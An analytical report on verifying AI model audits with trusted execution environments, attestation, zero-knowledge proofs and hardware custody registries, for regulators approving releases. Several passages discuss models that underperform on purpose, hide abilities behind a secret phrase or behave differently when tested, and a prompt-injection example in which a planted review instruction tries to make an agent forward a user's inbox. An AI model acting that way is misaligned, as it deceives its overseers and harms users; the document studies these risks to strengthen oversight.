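where $d_i$ is record number $i$, $h$ turns a record and its number into a large integer, and $q$ is a prime. In a toy version with $q = 101$, suppose three records hash to 7, 12 and 30. Multiplying 7 by 12 gives 84, and multiplying that by 30 and dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 96. Starting with 30 and then taking 7 and 12 also leaves 96. The record's number is part of the input because the operator could otherwise hand over record 5 when the program asked for record 2, and record 2 when it asked for record 5, without changing the total. The real system uses a prime of 2,048 bits. It works only if the program reads every record exactly once.

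An authority that knows the ordinary hash of a public dataset cannot compare it with a multiset hash. PAL\*M therefore has a separate statement in which the measured program computes both hashes from the same dataset and signs the pair. The authority could then follow a chain of statements from a known dataset, through training and fine-tuning, to a test score, without seeing the data or the weights.

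Chantasantitam and colleagues advertise an overhead of under 11% for common operations. They calculate it as a share of the total running time, which makes it look smaller than the usual comparison with the time the task takes without attestation. Their timings give these increases by the usual method:

| Task | Model | Data held inside the TEE | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing a data distribution | None | 0.02% | 74% |
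| Training | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.01% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | Three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1–2% |
| MMLU test | The same three models | 1–3% | 8–13% |

The last two columns differ because of the multiset hash. It adds about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the task, so it matters most when the task is quick. A dataset's distribution needs computing only once, which makes the 74% figure easier to accept. All these figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, since the comparison machine was already running Intel TDX.

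Attesting a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B increased the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, and almost all of the added time was spent hashing 15 gigabytes of weights. In a session of 50 prompts, the program hashed the weights only once, so attestation added 13% to the total time for that model and 4–7% for the other two.

On this evidence, attested tests and fine-tuning look practical for approval decisions, at least for models that fit on one GPU. Attested training from scratch is much further off. The largest model that PAL\*M trained from scratch has 124 million parameters, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work.

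### From an authentic score to a safe model

Suppose the authority holds a valid statement that the developer's model gave no harmful answers to the auditor's 500 prompts. The authority still has to decide whether the model is safe to release, and several things could be wrong even though every signature is valid.

The test may measure the wrong thing. Schnabl and colleagues call their three benchmarks safety benchmarks, but MMLU tests knowledge and XSum tests summarising. The third, ToxicChat, is more relevant, but only 1.78% of its messages, or about nine in a sample of 500, are jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. A low rate of toxic answers on such a test is weak evidence about how the model would respond to determined attackers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that even tests designed to provoke bad behaviour cover only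 the kinds of attack that the testers already know.

The test may also be too short. If a model gives no harmful answers to 500 randomly chosen prompts, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service handling a million prompts a day would give 6,000 harmful answers daily. Even this calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will send.

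An attested test can also mislead if the developer knows the questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer can construct training data so that a model trained on it in the normal way passes the audit but fails on other data from the same source. In one experiment, the model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh samples. Six of the nine published audit schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable. The paper covers audits that use cryptographic proofs instead of TEEs, but the weakness comes from the test data and would affect either kind.

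Their remedy is to make the test data independent of the model and of its training data. The developer has to commit to a model before learning anything about the questions. The audit protocol of Schnabl and colleagues has the right structure, because the program receives the model first and the developer never sees the questions. Their prototype did not meet the condition, since it used public benchmarks that any developer could have trained on. The auditor in the Google pilot came closer by using prompts that no model had processed before. Even hidden questions can become less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who could submit hundreds of slightly different models and see each score would gradually select one that suited those particular questions.

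Hiding the questions is less useful against a model that does badly on purpose. Schnabl and colleagues mention such models among the difficulties that audits face, citing van der Weij and colleagues' work on strategic underperformance in evaluations, but their protocols don't detect them. A developer might train a model to conceal an ability unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. A model might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them than with users. In both cases the TEE runs the model unaltered and the attested score correctly records the test results, but those results are misleading about what the model can do or how it behaves with users.

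Attestation could help by letting the auditor do more than question the model. Reuel and colleagues suggest that a verifier could use a TEE to run any test on the model's weights while keeping them confidential. An auditor might examine the model's internal activity, or fine-tune a copy to see whether a concealed ability appears. A model that hides its abilities might still pass these checks.

Schnabl and colleagues intend their preparation protocol to let a developer release a full model based on an audit of its quantised (compressed) copy. The signed statement proves that a known program made the copy from the original, but whether the two behave alike has to be tested, and the evidence so far is thin. In a separate comparison, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.2% and 57.5% on MMLU, counting valid answers only. Out of 500 prompts, the 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions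 gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers. These differences are too small to support any conclusion, including Schnabl and colleagues' suggestion that compression might hardly affect toxicity. The 2-bit version also gave the most unusable answers on MMLU, so it may have given the fewest toxic answers because it no longer works properly.

When an auditor tests for a dangerous ability, such as writing malicious software, a low score is reassuring, so a compressed copy that is slightly less capable than the original would make the original look safer than it is. The best solution is to test the version that the developer will release. PAL\*M did this with uncompressed models of up to 8 billion parameters on a single H100, and NVIDIA's confidential mode for eight GPUs should allow it for much larger ones. Authorities therefore have less and less reason to accept tests of compressed copies.

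Users rarely interact with a model on its own. Reuel and colleagues note that services such as ChatGPT consist of several models and components, including filters on inputs and outputs. Testing only the weights could make a service with a good filter look worse than it is, but testing the whole service reveals little about what the weights could do if someone removed the filter. If the authority's approval depends on a filter, the auditor has to test the model and the filter together, and the signed statement needs a hash of each.

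### Zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Luck and colleagues describe an audit that uses such proofs. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which keeps them secret but prevents the developer from changing them afterwards. The auditor supplies the test data. The developer runs the model on its own computers and produces a proof that the committed model achieved the stated score. The auditor then checks the proof. After release, the developer can attach a similar proof to each answer so that users know it came from the audited model.

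Such proofs can also cover training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the training data and the weights, then proves that the weights were produced by training on that data. Auditors can then request the result of any calculation on the committed data and weights, with a proof that it is correct.

Zero-knowledge proofs are attractive because nobody has to trust a chip maker. A proof is convincing no matter whose machine produced it, provided that the mathematics is sound and the proof software has no serious bugs. With a TEE, someone who stole the manufacturer's keys could forge a score, and in the AWS prototype all parties had to trust Amazon. The parties could reduce that dependence by running the audit on several vendors' hardware, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware might then leak the weights.

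The main obstacle is the time that proofs take. Asokan, citing research from 2024, gives about 13 minutes to prove a single inference by a large language model. At that speed, proving 500 answers that each need one inference would take four and a half days. By comparison, PAL\*M ran all of MMLU's thousands of questions on Llama-3.1-8B in about eight minutes, including attestation. Proving a whole training run would take even longer, because training takes many thousands of steps and Asokan gives about 15 minutes for one. Chantasantitam and colleagues identify the model in that case as VGG11, a fairly small image classifier.

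These timings are two years old, and proof systems have been improving. In 2024, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* presented proofs for an image model at the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and left language models to future work. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) still describes full proofs as several orders of magnitude slower than running the model without them. For TEEs, it cites slowdowns of 1.05 to 2.13 times, although these are for small image models.

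One compromise in that paper is to prove only a random sample of answers. The developer commits to all the answers, and full proofs accompany only a fraction $\alpha$ of them. If the developer has falsified $k$ answers and cannot predict which ones will need a proof, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^k$$

With 500 answers and $\alpha$ at 2%, the developer would need to produce about ten proofs, which would take roughly two hours at 13 minutes each. If it had falsified 50 answers, enough to raise the model's score by ten percentage points, the auditor would catch it about 64% of the time. Raising $\alpha$ to 10% would increase that to over 99%, but the proofs would take about eleven hours.

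Even if proofs required less computation, they would still not keep the auditor's test secret. The developer usually produces the proof, which hides the weights but requires the developer to see the questions. Luck and colleagues conclude that reusing test data which the developer has largely seen is unlikely to be secure, so the auditor would need new questions for every audit. A TEE can hide both the weights and the questions. So can *secure multi-party computation*, in which several computers calculate jointly on data that none of them can read in full, but Duddu and colleagues reject it because it is slow and each verifier has to take part in the calculation.

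In the running example, the auditor wants to keep its questions and the model is large, so a TEE is the only practical method today. A zero-knowledge proof would suit a small model and a disposable test, especially if the parties could not agree on a chip maker to trust. Asokan's design accepts both zero-knowledge certificates and hardware attestations, so a developer could use the slower zero-knowledge proofs for the few claims where the parties least want to rely on the hardware.

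## Whether the system in use is the one that was approved

Attestors approve a system as it stands when they examine it. Besides weights, the developer's service includes a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), filters, settings, tools such as web search, and the serving software that connects them. *Beyond Training* argues that an AI agent's capability depends as much on this surrounding software as on the model. A developer could turn an approved chatbot into a very different product by connecting it to a company's email and payment systems, and the model digest would not change.

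### What a launch measurement covers

The launch measurement does not cover anything that reaches the machine after startup, so the measured software has to check it separately.

| Part of the system | In the launch measurement? | What can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel and startup programs | Usually | Comparison with a reference value |
| Serving software | Only if it is in the measured image | Building it into the image |
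| Settings on a separate disk | No | Measuring them, or fixing them in the image |
| Weights and system prompt | Usually not | A measured program that hashes them on loading and stops if the hash is wrong |
| GPU firmware and mode | No | The GPU's own report |
| A filter on another machine | No | That machine's own report |
| Models and tools reached over a network | No | At most, a record of what the measured program sent and received |

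WhatsApp's Private Processing is a good test of how well this works. Meta built it so that a language model could summarise users' encrypted messages without Meta being able to read them. One confidential virtual machine receives the messages, another runs the model, and a third checks the summary with a second model. The user's phone verifies the first machine, which verifies the other two. The phone also requires proof that the measurement is in a transparency log run by another company, Cloudflare. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on a separate review of the service, the log also holds hashes of the prompts given to the model.

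*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a pre-launch audit by six Trail of Bits consultants. With the source code and access to running machines, they found 28 problems, eight of high severity. Two of those eight were gaps in the measurement.

The first problem was that each virtual machine, at startup, copied files from a disk that the host computer supplied and nobody measured. One of the files set options for a program that ran with full privileges. An employee with access to the host could have used that file to make the virtual machine run foreign code, and the attestation would still have passed.

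The other gap was in the tables that describe a virtual machine's hardware to it. These tables can contain small programs that the kernel runs during startup and that can read and write memory. The host supplied the tables too, and the launch measurement did not include them.

Meta fixed both problems. It now accepts only settings on a fixed list and rejects values that are too long or contain unusual characters. For the hardware tables, it put the expected digest into the launch measurement and added a boot program that checks the actual tables against that digest. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes from these cases that developers should either measure each piece of data that a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile.

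Either remedy can protect users' messages from foreign code. For an approval, though, the measurement has to include a setting's value if the attestors' judgement depended on it. Checking the format isn't enough, because a filter that blocks answers above a risk score of 0.1 behaves very differently from one that blocks them above 0.9, and both values are well formed.

The audit also found that the virtual machines turned on the GPU's confidential mode but never checked its attestation report, so data could have gone to a device that only appeared to be a protected GPU. Meta has since added the check. Attestation is harder to apply to tools. Meta's white paper on the service has a section on web search, for example, but measuring Meta's machines can't guarantee what a search engine will return in the future.

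### How a digest can fail to identify a model

Meta's weights and prompts were too sensitive to publish, so it put their digests in the log and let contracted reviewers see the contents. Each digest covered a folder. The software hashed every file in the folder, put the hashes in alphabetical order of file name, and hashed the resulting list:

$$D = H(H(f_1) \,\|\, H(f_2) \,\|\, \dots)$$

Here $f_1$ is the content of the first file and $f_2$ that of the second. The names of the files determine their order but are not themselves part of the hash. Suppose the serving software always loads the file called "model", and the developer submits a folder that also contains an altered set of weights labelled as a backup:

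| | First file | Second file |
|---|---|---|
| Folder the auditor approved | "backup": altered weights | "model": tested weights |
| Folder on the running machine | "model": altered weights | "old": tested weights |

In both folders the altered weights come first and the tested weights second, so the folders have the same digest. The service loads the tested model from the approved folder and the altered model from the other. This doesn't require breaking the hash function, because the digest identifies only a list of file contents, not which of them the software will use as its model.

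The trick works only with content that was already in the approved folder, so a reviewer who asked about every unused file might catch it. Hess and colleagues recommend hashing the folder as a single archive that preserves names and structure. They also recommend including the intended purpose in the hash, so that the machine can reject a file approved for something else.

The report's summary lists this problem as resolved, but its detailed results mark it as unresolved, and Meta confirms there that it was still considering a longer-term fix. Meta argues that the weights and prompts cannot make the machine run unmeasured code, and that internal controls make the attack less feasible. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that someone will steal messages, but a poor one for a public authority, because a service can run the wrong model without running any unmeasured code.

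A digest can also be correct but come from the wrong log or the wrong kind of machine. WhatsApp's software originally accepted a proof from any of Meta's logs, including test logs with few access controls. It also did not check what kind of machine a proof belonged to, so a summariser could ask for the summary checker and reach another summariser with a valid attestation. Meta now restricts the logs to a trusted set, but its software still does not require a specific type of machine for each request, although the auditors advised this. If approval depends on a filter that runs on its own machine, the attestation has to show that the answer went through that machine.

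### Reproducible builds

A complete measurement is still a hash of a compiled program, but people review source code. A *reproducible build* turns the same source into an identical file every time, so an auditor can compile the reviewed source and check that its hash matches the measurement. Without one, the machine may be running a different program from the one the auditor read.

Meta's builds were not reproducible. Developers compiled the boot program by hand and kept it in internal storage, from which the deployment process fetched it. Hess and colleagues explain how a single engineer could have exploited this. The boot program compares the hash of each file it loads with an expected 32-byte hash. An engineer could replace it with a version that compares only the first four bytes. This version would behave normally in every test, and Meta would publish its measurement in the log as usual.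 But four bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer could find a malicious file whose hash starts with the expected four bytes.

Meta has since automated its builds and now tracks the origin of each component, which gives it better assurance about its own software. Outsiders still cannot rebuild the full image, so they cannot determine from source code alone what runs on the machines. Hess and colleagues rate the problem as partly resolved. They suggest that publishing a new measurement should require two engineers, one from the team that made the change and one from an independent security team.

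The service was judged by a standard of "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code as long as someone is likely to find it eventually. This deters employees from planting backdoors, because they risk exposure. An authority that approves releases needs a stricter standard, because it has to know what the software is before the public uses it. If the build is not reproducible, the auditor could compile the image from the source it has reviewed and give it to the cloud operator, but the other parties would then have to trust the auditor's computer.

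Published source code also has to be understandable. Gloria Z points out that a user who has verified a service's code still has to work out whether that code guarantees privacy or guarantees that the service will keep all of their data.

### From launch to runtime

A launch measurement does not change while the machine runs. If someone exploits a bug three hours after startup and takes over the serving software, the next report will contain the same measurement. A fresh nonce shows that the machine is responding now, but not that its memory is still in its original state.

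An attacker can compromise a system through files it loads after launch. WhatsApp's machines at first loaded model weights in a common machine-learning format that can also contain executable code, so an attacker could have used a file that everyone regarded as data to take control of the machine. Meta has switched to software that does not accept this format.

A check can also be included in the measurement and still have no effect. WhatsApp's virtual machines were meant to compare the hashes of weights and prompts with the log before starting. When the auditors altered a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service started anyway. Users had no way to notice, because the measurement correctly identified the program, which checked the files and ignored the result. Hess and colleagues recommend *negative tests*, in which testers deliberately break each component and confirm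 that the machine does not start. An approver could ask for the results of these tests along with the measurement.

### Evidence about individual answers

Schnabl and colleagues' protocol ties a user's session to the audited model. Jin and colleagues' system, Proof-of-Guardrail, aims more narrowly to show that a named filter handled a particular answer.

The filter is part of a wrapper program whose code is published. The wrapper starts inside the TEE, and the developer loads the agent as a secret input only after the TEE has measured the wrapper. The wrapper passes all traffic between the agent and the outside world through the filter. For each request, it hashes the user's input and the final answer together, and the TEE signs that hash along with the wrapper's measurement. The user compares the measurement with the published code and recomputes the hash from the input and answer.

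Jin and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and compared it with the same agent on an ordinary machine:

| Task | Time without TEE | Time with TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Answers to the content-filter prompts | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact-checking filter | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Answers to the fact-checking prompts | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

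Signing added about 0.1 seconds per answer, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. The paper gives an average slowdown of 34%, but that covers only the first two rows; all four average 30%. These delays would hardly bother someone chatting with a bot. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that can run the agent, because an enclave must hold all its software in memory.

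Besides the risk that a developer will learn to get round a published filter, the paper gives these reasons not to read such a proof as a proof of safety:

- The filter makes mistakes. As well as missing unsafe material, the content filter was wrong in 41% of the cases it flagged as unsafe.
- A bug in the wrapper might let the agent bypass the filter, for instance by running commands inside the enclave. Allowing developers to load only prompts, and no executable code, would reduce this risk.
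- Somebody has to decide which filters are good enough. The paper leaves this to the research community, since most users will not evaluate a filter themselves.

In the experiment, both GPT-5.1 and the model behind the content filter ran on other companies' servers, which the program called over the internet. The attestation showed that the measured code had sent the text to an address that was supposed to run Llama Guard 3, but it could not show which model replied. According to the paper, verifiers must decide whether to trust such services. An authority that had approved a specific filter model would want that model inside a TEE as well.

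The design leaves the agent unmeasured to keep it secret, so the developer could replace it every day and every proof would remain valid. This suits a user who wants a minimum level of protection from an unknown bot. An authority that approved one particular agent would also need the signed statement to include a digest of that agent.

### Recording each step of an agent's run

An agent may take dozens of actions before it answers, and any of them could do harm. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes a system that checks and records each action. The system is designed for *regulatory sandboxes*, the supervised test environments that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up.

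KNOX uses one model to plan and another to act. The planner sees only the user's request, before any outside text can influence it. It writes a manifest that lists the expected tool calls in order, the operating-system functions they need, the laws that apply and the conditions for stopping. The acting model then proposes steps one at a time, and a monitor compares each step with the manifest. For example, a user might ask for an emailed summary of product reviews, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The acting model may follow that instruction, but the forwarding step is not in the manifest, so the monitor blocks it and records the attempt.

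Each record becomes a link in a chain:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, m_i)$$

where $m_i$ is the hash of record $i$ and $c_i$ is the value of the chain after it. Anyone who deletes, alters or reorders a record changes the final value. Anyone could also compute a consistent chain for an invented run, so the TEE signs the final value together with a hash of the record's overall structure. One hardware report then covers the whole run, and several regulators can check it independently. Duddu and colleagues built a prototype with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, and put the cost of attestation at under 1%.

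The checks differ in reliability. KNOX can compare a tool call with the manifest exactly, but it has no exact test for whether an action complies with privacy law, so it uses a language model to judge that. The model's verdict can be wrong, and the signed record proves only what the verdict was.

KNOX's restrictions on files and operating-system functions change with every request, so the launch measurement cannot include them either. The manifest lists them, but Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware report does not directly prove that the machine applied them. They suggest adding the active restrictions to one of Intel's runtime registers, but leave this to future work.

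The test tasks came from a benchmark with 333 tools, which the researchers turned into functions that return placeholder text. The results are therefore hard to extend to open-ended work, where the right next step often depends on what the last tool returned and a plan fixed in advance would block many legitimate steps. The threat model is also mild for an approval decision. The attacker can plant malicious text in outside sources, but the models are standard ones from trusted public sources.

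Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators could allow deployment only if the share of blocked actions stays below some threshold. That share would be meaningful only if the regulator saw every run. If the machine crashes or its operator pauses it, KNOX discards the current run, including the unfinished evidence. An operator could therefore stop a run that was going badly and start again. Registering each run in a public log before it begins would at least reveal that runs were missing.

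### Machines that nobody has declared

A valid report describes only one virtual machine. Another machine may be running the same model without a filter, or training a new one. The developer could answer every request from the authority with genuine evidence from compliant machines and never mention the others.

A small undeclared share of a large data centre can do a lot of work. Take a site with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, and suppose the operator leaves 1% of them out of its reports:

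$$100 \times 10^{15} = 10^{17} \text{ operations per second}$$

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{17}} = 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 116 \text{ days}$$

At full speed, the hidden GPUs could perform $10^{24}$ operations in under four months. At 40% of that speed, a more realistic rate for a long training run, they would take about 290 days. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. At full speed, the hidden 1% would need over three years to reach that threshold, while a hidden 10% would need 116 days. But *Beyond Training* warns that a developer can make up for less training by letting a model compute longer when it answers, and suggests that a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations might then perform as well as one trained with $10^{26}$.

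An approved model can be run without its safeguards on relatively few GPUs. If each copy of a trillion-parameter model needs six B200 GPUs, 100 B200s could hold 16 unfiltered copies.

Checks on the user's side solve part of the problem. WhatsApp's app will not connect to a machine without valid evidence, so an undeclared machine cannot serve people who use the genuine app. The app also sends its requests through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the sender's network address. Meta intended this to prevent anyone from steering a chosen user to a compromised machine. The relay would also help an auditor who makes spot checks, because an operator that can recognise the auditor can always send the auditor's requests to a compliant machine.

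Neither measure reveals a machine that serves no public users. To find such machines, the authority needs a list of all the hardware and a way to check that the list is complete. Meta now publishes a digest of the certificate of each processor that the service uses. Hess and colleagues see this as a basis for future checks of the inventory, but note that outsiders cannot yet confirm the integrity of the listed chips. An inspector would still have to compare such a list with purchase records, electricity use and the machines in the building. Gloria Z likewise treats making a data centre verifiable as a problem to solve after making a service verifiable. *Beyond Training* rates none of its twenty mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the machines itself.

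### When to approve again

If every changed hash required a new vote, the attestors would be voting on security patches while the service ran on vulnerable software. If no change did, the approval would soon describe a system that no longer exists. An approval rule can avoid both by stating in advance what each kind of change requires:

| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuned or compressed versions | New tests and a new approval |
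| New tools, or wider permissions for existing ones | New tests of what the system can do with them, and a new approval |
| New system prompt, filter or filter setting | Repeat the tests that depended on it; the auditor signs again |
| New serving software meant to behave identically | Rebuild from source, confirm the measurement and repeat a sample of the tests |
| Security patch to firmware or the operating system | Install at once under a standing permission; withdraw the old version |
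| More machines with the same measurements | No new approval; add them to the inventory |

The more a single measurement covers, the harder it is to tell these changes apart. Meta was considering a design that measures each application separately from the system beneath it, so that reviewers would not have to re-examine everything after every update. Hess and colleagues warned that, because the underlying system would report the application's measurement, an application that broke out of its container could make that system report a false one. Separate measurements therefore reduce the review needed after an update but give an approver weaker evidence about the application.

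Approvals also need an end date, because a system can become unsafe without changing. WhatsApp's log proofs originally never expired. If researchers had found a serious flaw in an old image and Meta had replaced it, someone could have started the old image again and phones would have accepted it. Proofs for these images now last three weeks. The auditors suggested 24 hours, which would reduce the longest possible exposure after a flaw is discovered from three weeks to one day, but the service would then depend on the log being available every day. The auditors also recommended building a minimum version number into the app.

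The evidence from an individual machine should be much fresher than that. WhatsApp's reports at first contained nothing specific to the user's connection. Trail of Bits expl ​ains that an attacker who stole one machine's keys could therefore have replayed its report indefinitely from a server anywhere. Each report now includes a random value from the user's connection and is valid only for that connection.

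For the running example, this suggests a new report for every connection, a daily proof that the image is still on the approved list, and a fixed date, perhaps some months away, by which the auditor must test the model again even if nothing has changed. Since a report from a long-running machine only repeats its launch measurement, the rule should also require regular restarts. A restart clears anything that has entered memory since launch, unless it came from a file that the machine loads again.

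## How far a valid signature can be trusted

Checks on nonces, reference values and expiry dates all depend on the fact that only a genuine chip can sign with its key. Someone who has copied the key can write a report with any measurements, add the verifier's fresh nonce and sign it. The signature, nonce and measurements would all pass.

### Keys that researchers have extracted

Companies that relied on TEEs used to argue that stealing a key took a laboratory and expensive equipment, and one earlier study priced the equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) reports extracting signing keys from fully updated Intel servers with equipment costing under $1,000, and passing NVIDIA's attestation check for workloads that had no protection. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, report a software-only attack that extracts the factory-set secret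 behind the signing keys of AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*, another 2026 attack lets a malicious cloud host forge AMD reports without physical access.

Requiring a minimum firmware version gives no protection against the Intel attack, because the machines were already up to date. It doesn't help on Milan either, because whoever holds the factory-set secret can sign as the newest version. Nesting the GPU's report inside the CPU's also stops working once the CPU's key has leaked, because the CPU's signature joins the two.

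A stolen key works away from the machine it came from. The developer in the running example could buy a server of the same type, extract its key and present forged reports as if they came from the cloud, all without breaking into the cloud operator's building.

### Why the vendors regard physical attacks as out of scope

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research extends earlier attacks to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but says physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for an attack that requires physical access, though it notes that AMD did not have to cover the attack.

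Intel could not easily fix the problem even if it changed its position. It told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware stays in service. Intel's older TEE for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version uses weaker encryption so that it can protect a terabyte, which a large model needs.

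Shen and Qin's attack needs no physical access, so AMD replied to it differently. AMD said no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That flaw dates from 2021, but it is in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite.

The vendors never promised that attestation would hold up against an owner who can open the server, which makes sense for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents a cloud machine mostly worries about other tenants, hackers and dishonest administrators, few of whom can open the server. In an approval, the server may belong to the company whose claims the authority is checking, and that company can open it at any time and has a reason to.

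### Tying a report to whoever holds the machine

The obvious response is to find out who physically controls the machine and how well they guard it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, calls this custody and treats it as a separate layer of evidence alongside isolation and measurement.

A verifier can check a chip's custody even if some keys have leaked, because the vendor's certificate normally ties each signing key to one chip's identifier. A forger with a stolen key can invent measurements but cannot change that identifier, so the forged report still identifies the chip the key came from. If the verifier accepts only chips on a list of those known to be in guarded buildings, it will reject a report signed with a key from the developer's own server. Several organisations now offer ways to build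 such a list.

**AMD's provider-specific keys**, called VLEKs, have certificates that name the cloud company but omit the chip identifier, so a verifier cannot use them to single out one compromised machine in that company's fleet. AMD keeps a secret seed for each registered cloud company. The company requests a VLEK for a particular machine, and the firmware then signs reports with it instead of the chip's own key. Shen and Qin point out that the machine receives the VLEK through a channel secured by its ordinary key, so a VLEK is no safer than the chip it is sent to.

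**Intel's ownership endorsements.** A Platform Ownership Endorsement is a signed statement that the machine with a given identifier belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by three Intel employees, describes the format. The owner or someone acting for it signs the endorsement, not Intel. The verifier compares the identifier in the endorsement with the one in the machine's evidence and, if they match, passes the owner's name to the relying party. The relying party must decide whose endorsements to trust, because the draft sets up no central authority. Intel has released free tools for creating and checking the endorsements, but they work only with Intel processors.

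**Google's host registry.** Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to look up a chip's identifier in a public list of Google's machines. Each entry gives the machine's zone and when Google last renewed its certificates. A separate check ties the report to one virtual machine, so a customer cannot pass off another's report as its own. Flashbots, a company that runs Ethereum services in TEEs, already uses the registry in its verification software but would prefer POEs because any hosting company could issue them.

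**TEE Anchor.** Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a system that any organisation can use with Intel, AMD or Arm processors. It works as follows:

1. An administrator takes the vendor's certificate or a signed report from each machine, checks it against the vendor's root key and reads the chip identifier.
2. The organisation puts the identifier into a certificate of its own, signs it and publishes it.
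3. When a report arrives, the verifier first performs the ordinary attestation check and stops if that fails.
4. The verifier checks the organisation's certificate and compares its chip identifier with the one in the vendor's evidence. It can also check a list of machines that the organisation has withdrawn.

The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, adding 36% to an ordinary check of roughly 14 milliseconds on the same computer. On Intel's older SGX, it took 5.5 milliseconds, or 4.5% of a check that included a call to a Microsoft service. Both times are negligible compared with a joint CPU and GPU check, which takes about a second. Sakurai had no Arm hardware with this feature and tested the Arm version with an emulator.

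TEE Anchor assumes that the endorsing organisation is honest and keeps intruders out. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines and makes the organisation responsible for its supply chain. POEs, VLEKs and Google's registry depend on the same assumption. A certificate records only that the organisation once registered a chip, so if someone later moves the server to an unguarded building, the certificate stays valid until the organisation withdraws it.

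Two related projects are called Proof of Cloud. The design by Rezabek and colleagues ties a report to the security chip in the same computer, with a certificate from the cloud company. According to Sakurai, consulting that chip takes about 550 milliseconds, or 300 if the chip is virtual. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations, runs a shared registry of chips and their physical locations. Adding a machine takes a majority vote. zkVerify (2025), one of the members, reports that several members check and sign every entry.

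The alliance's registry is the only one of these systems that does not depend on a single organisation's honesty, but it is the least developed. The Ritual engineer found that only its first level, in which people visit and identify the hardware, was operating. A second level would use Rezabek and colleagues' design, and a third would monitor machines continuously. Visiting every processor is slow, which might be acceptable for one audit machine but not for a service that runs on thousands.

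| System | Who vouches for the machine | Which machines |
|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, at a cloud company's request | AMD machines in registered clouds |
| POE | The owner, or someone acting for it | Intel |
| Google's registry | Google | Intel TDX machines in Google's cloud |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several members jointly | Machines that members have checked |

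All of them identify the CPU, not the GPU. This is less of a gap than it seems, because if a trustworthy party holds the CPU and it has loaded the right boot program, that program can check the attached GPU. But someone still has to protect the GPU from tampering, and a registry entry for the CPU doesn't show that the attached GPU is the original one.

Custody also does not protect against flaws that a cloud operator can exploit through software, so the verifier still has to require up-to-date firmware and reject hardware, such as Milan, for which an update is not enough. A chip vendor that misused its own root key could certify any identifier.

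### A cloud, a developer's data centre and a rival state's facility

The authority should not give equal weight to three identical reports from correctly endorsed machines if one machine is in a commercial cloud, another is in the developer's own data centre, and the third is in a facility run by a rival state.

A cloud operator usually has little to gain from helping a customer deceive an authority. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, reasoning that it would lose far more in reputation and revenue by attacking its own hardware than it could gain. The Ritual engineer adds that an attacker would have to get equipment past armed guards and biometric locks, install it on a working server and retrieve the data, and that several people would probably notice. An attestation report from a cloud server therefore deserves considerable weight, but mainly if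 an endorsement shows that the machine belongs to the cloud operator, since otherwise the report could have come from a server in the developer's office.

This reasoning fails if the cloud operator is not independent of the developer. In the Google pilot, an endorsement from Google would have confirmed only that the developer held the hardware. A cloud company that owns a large share of the developer has a similar conflict of interest.

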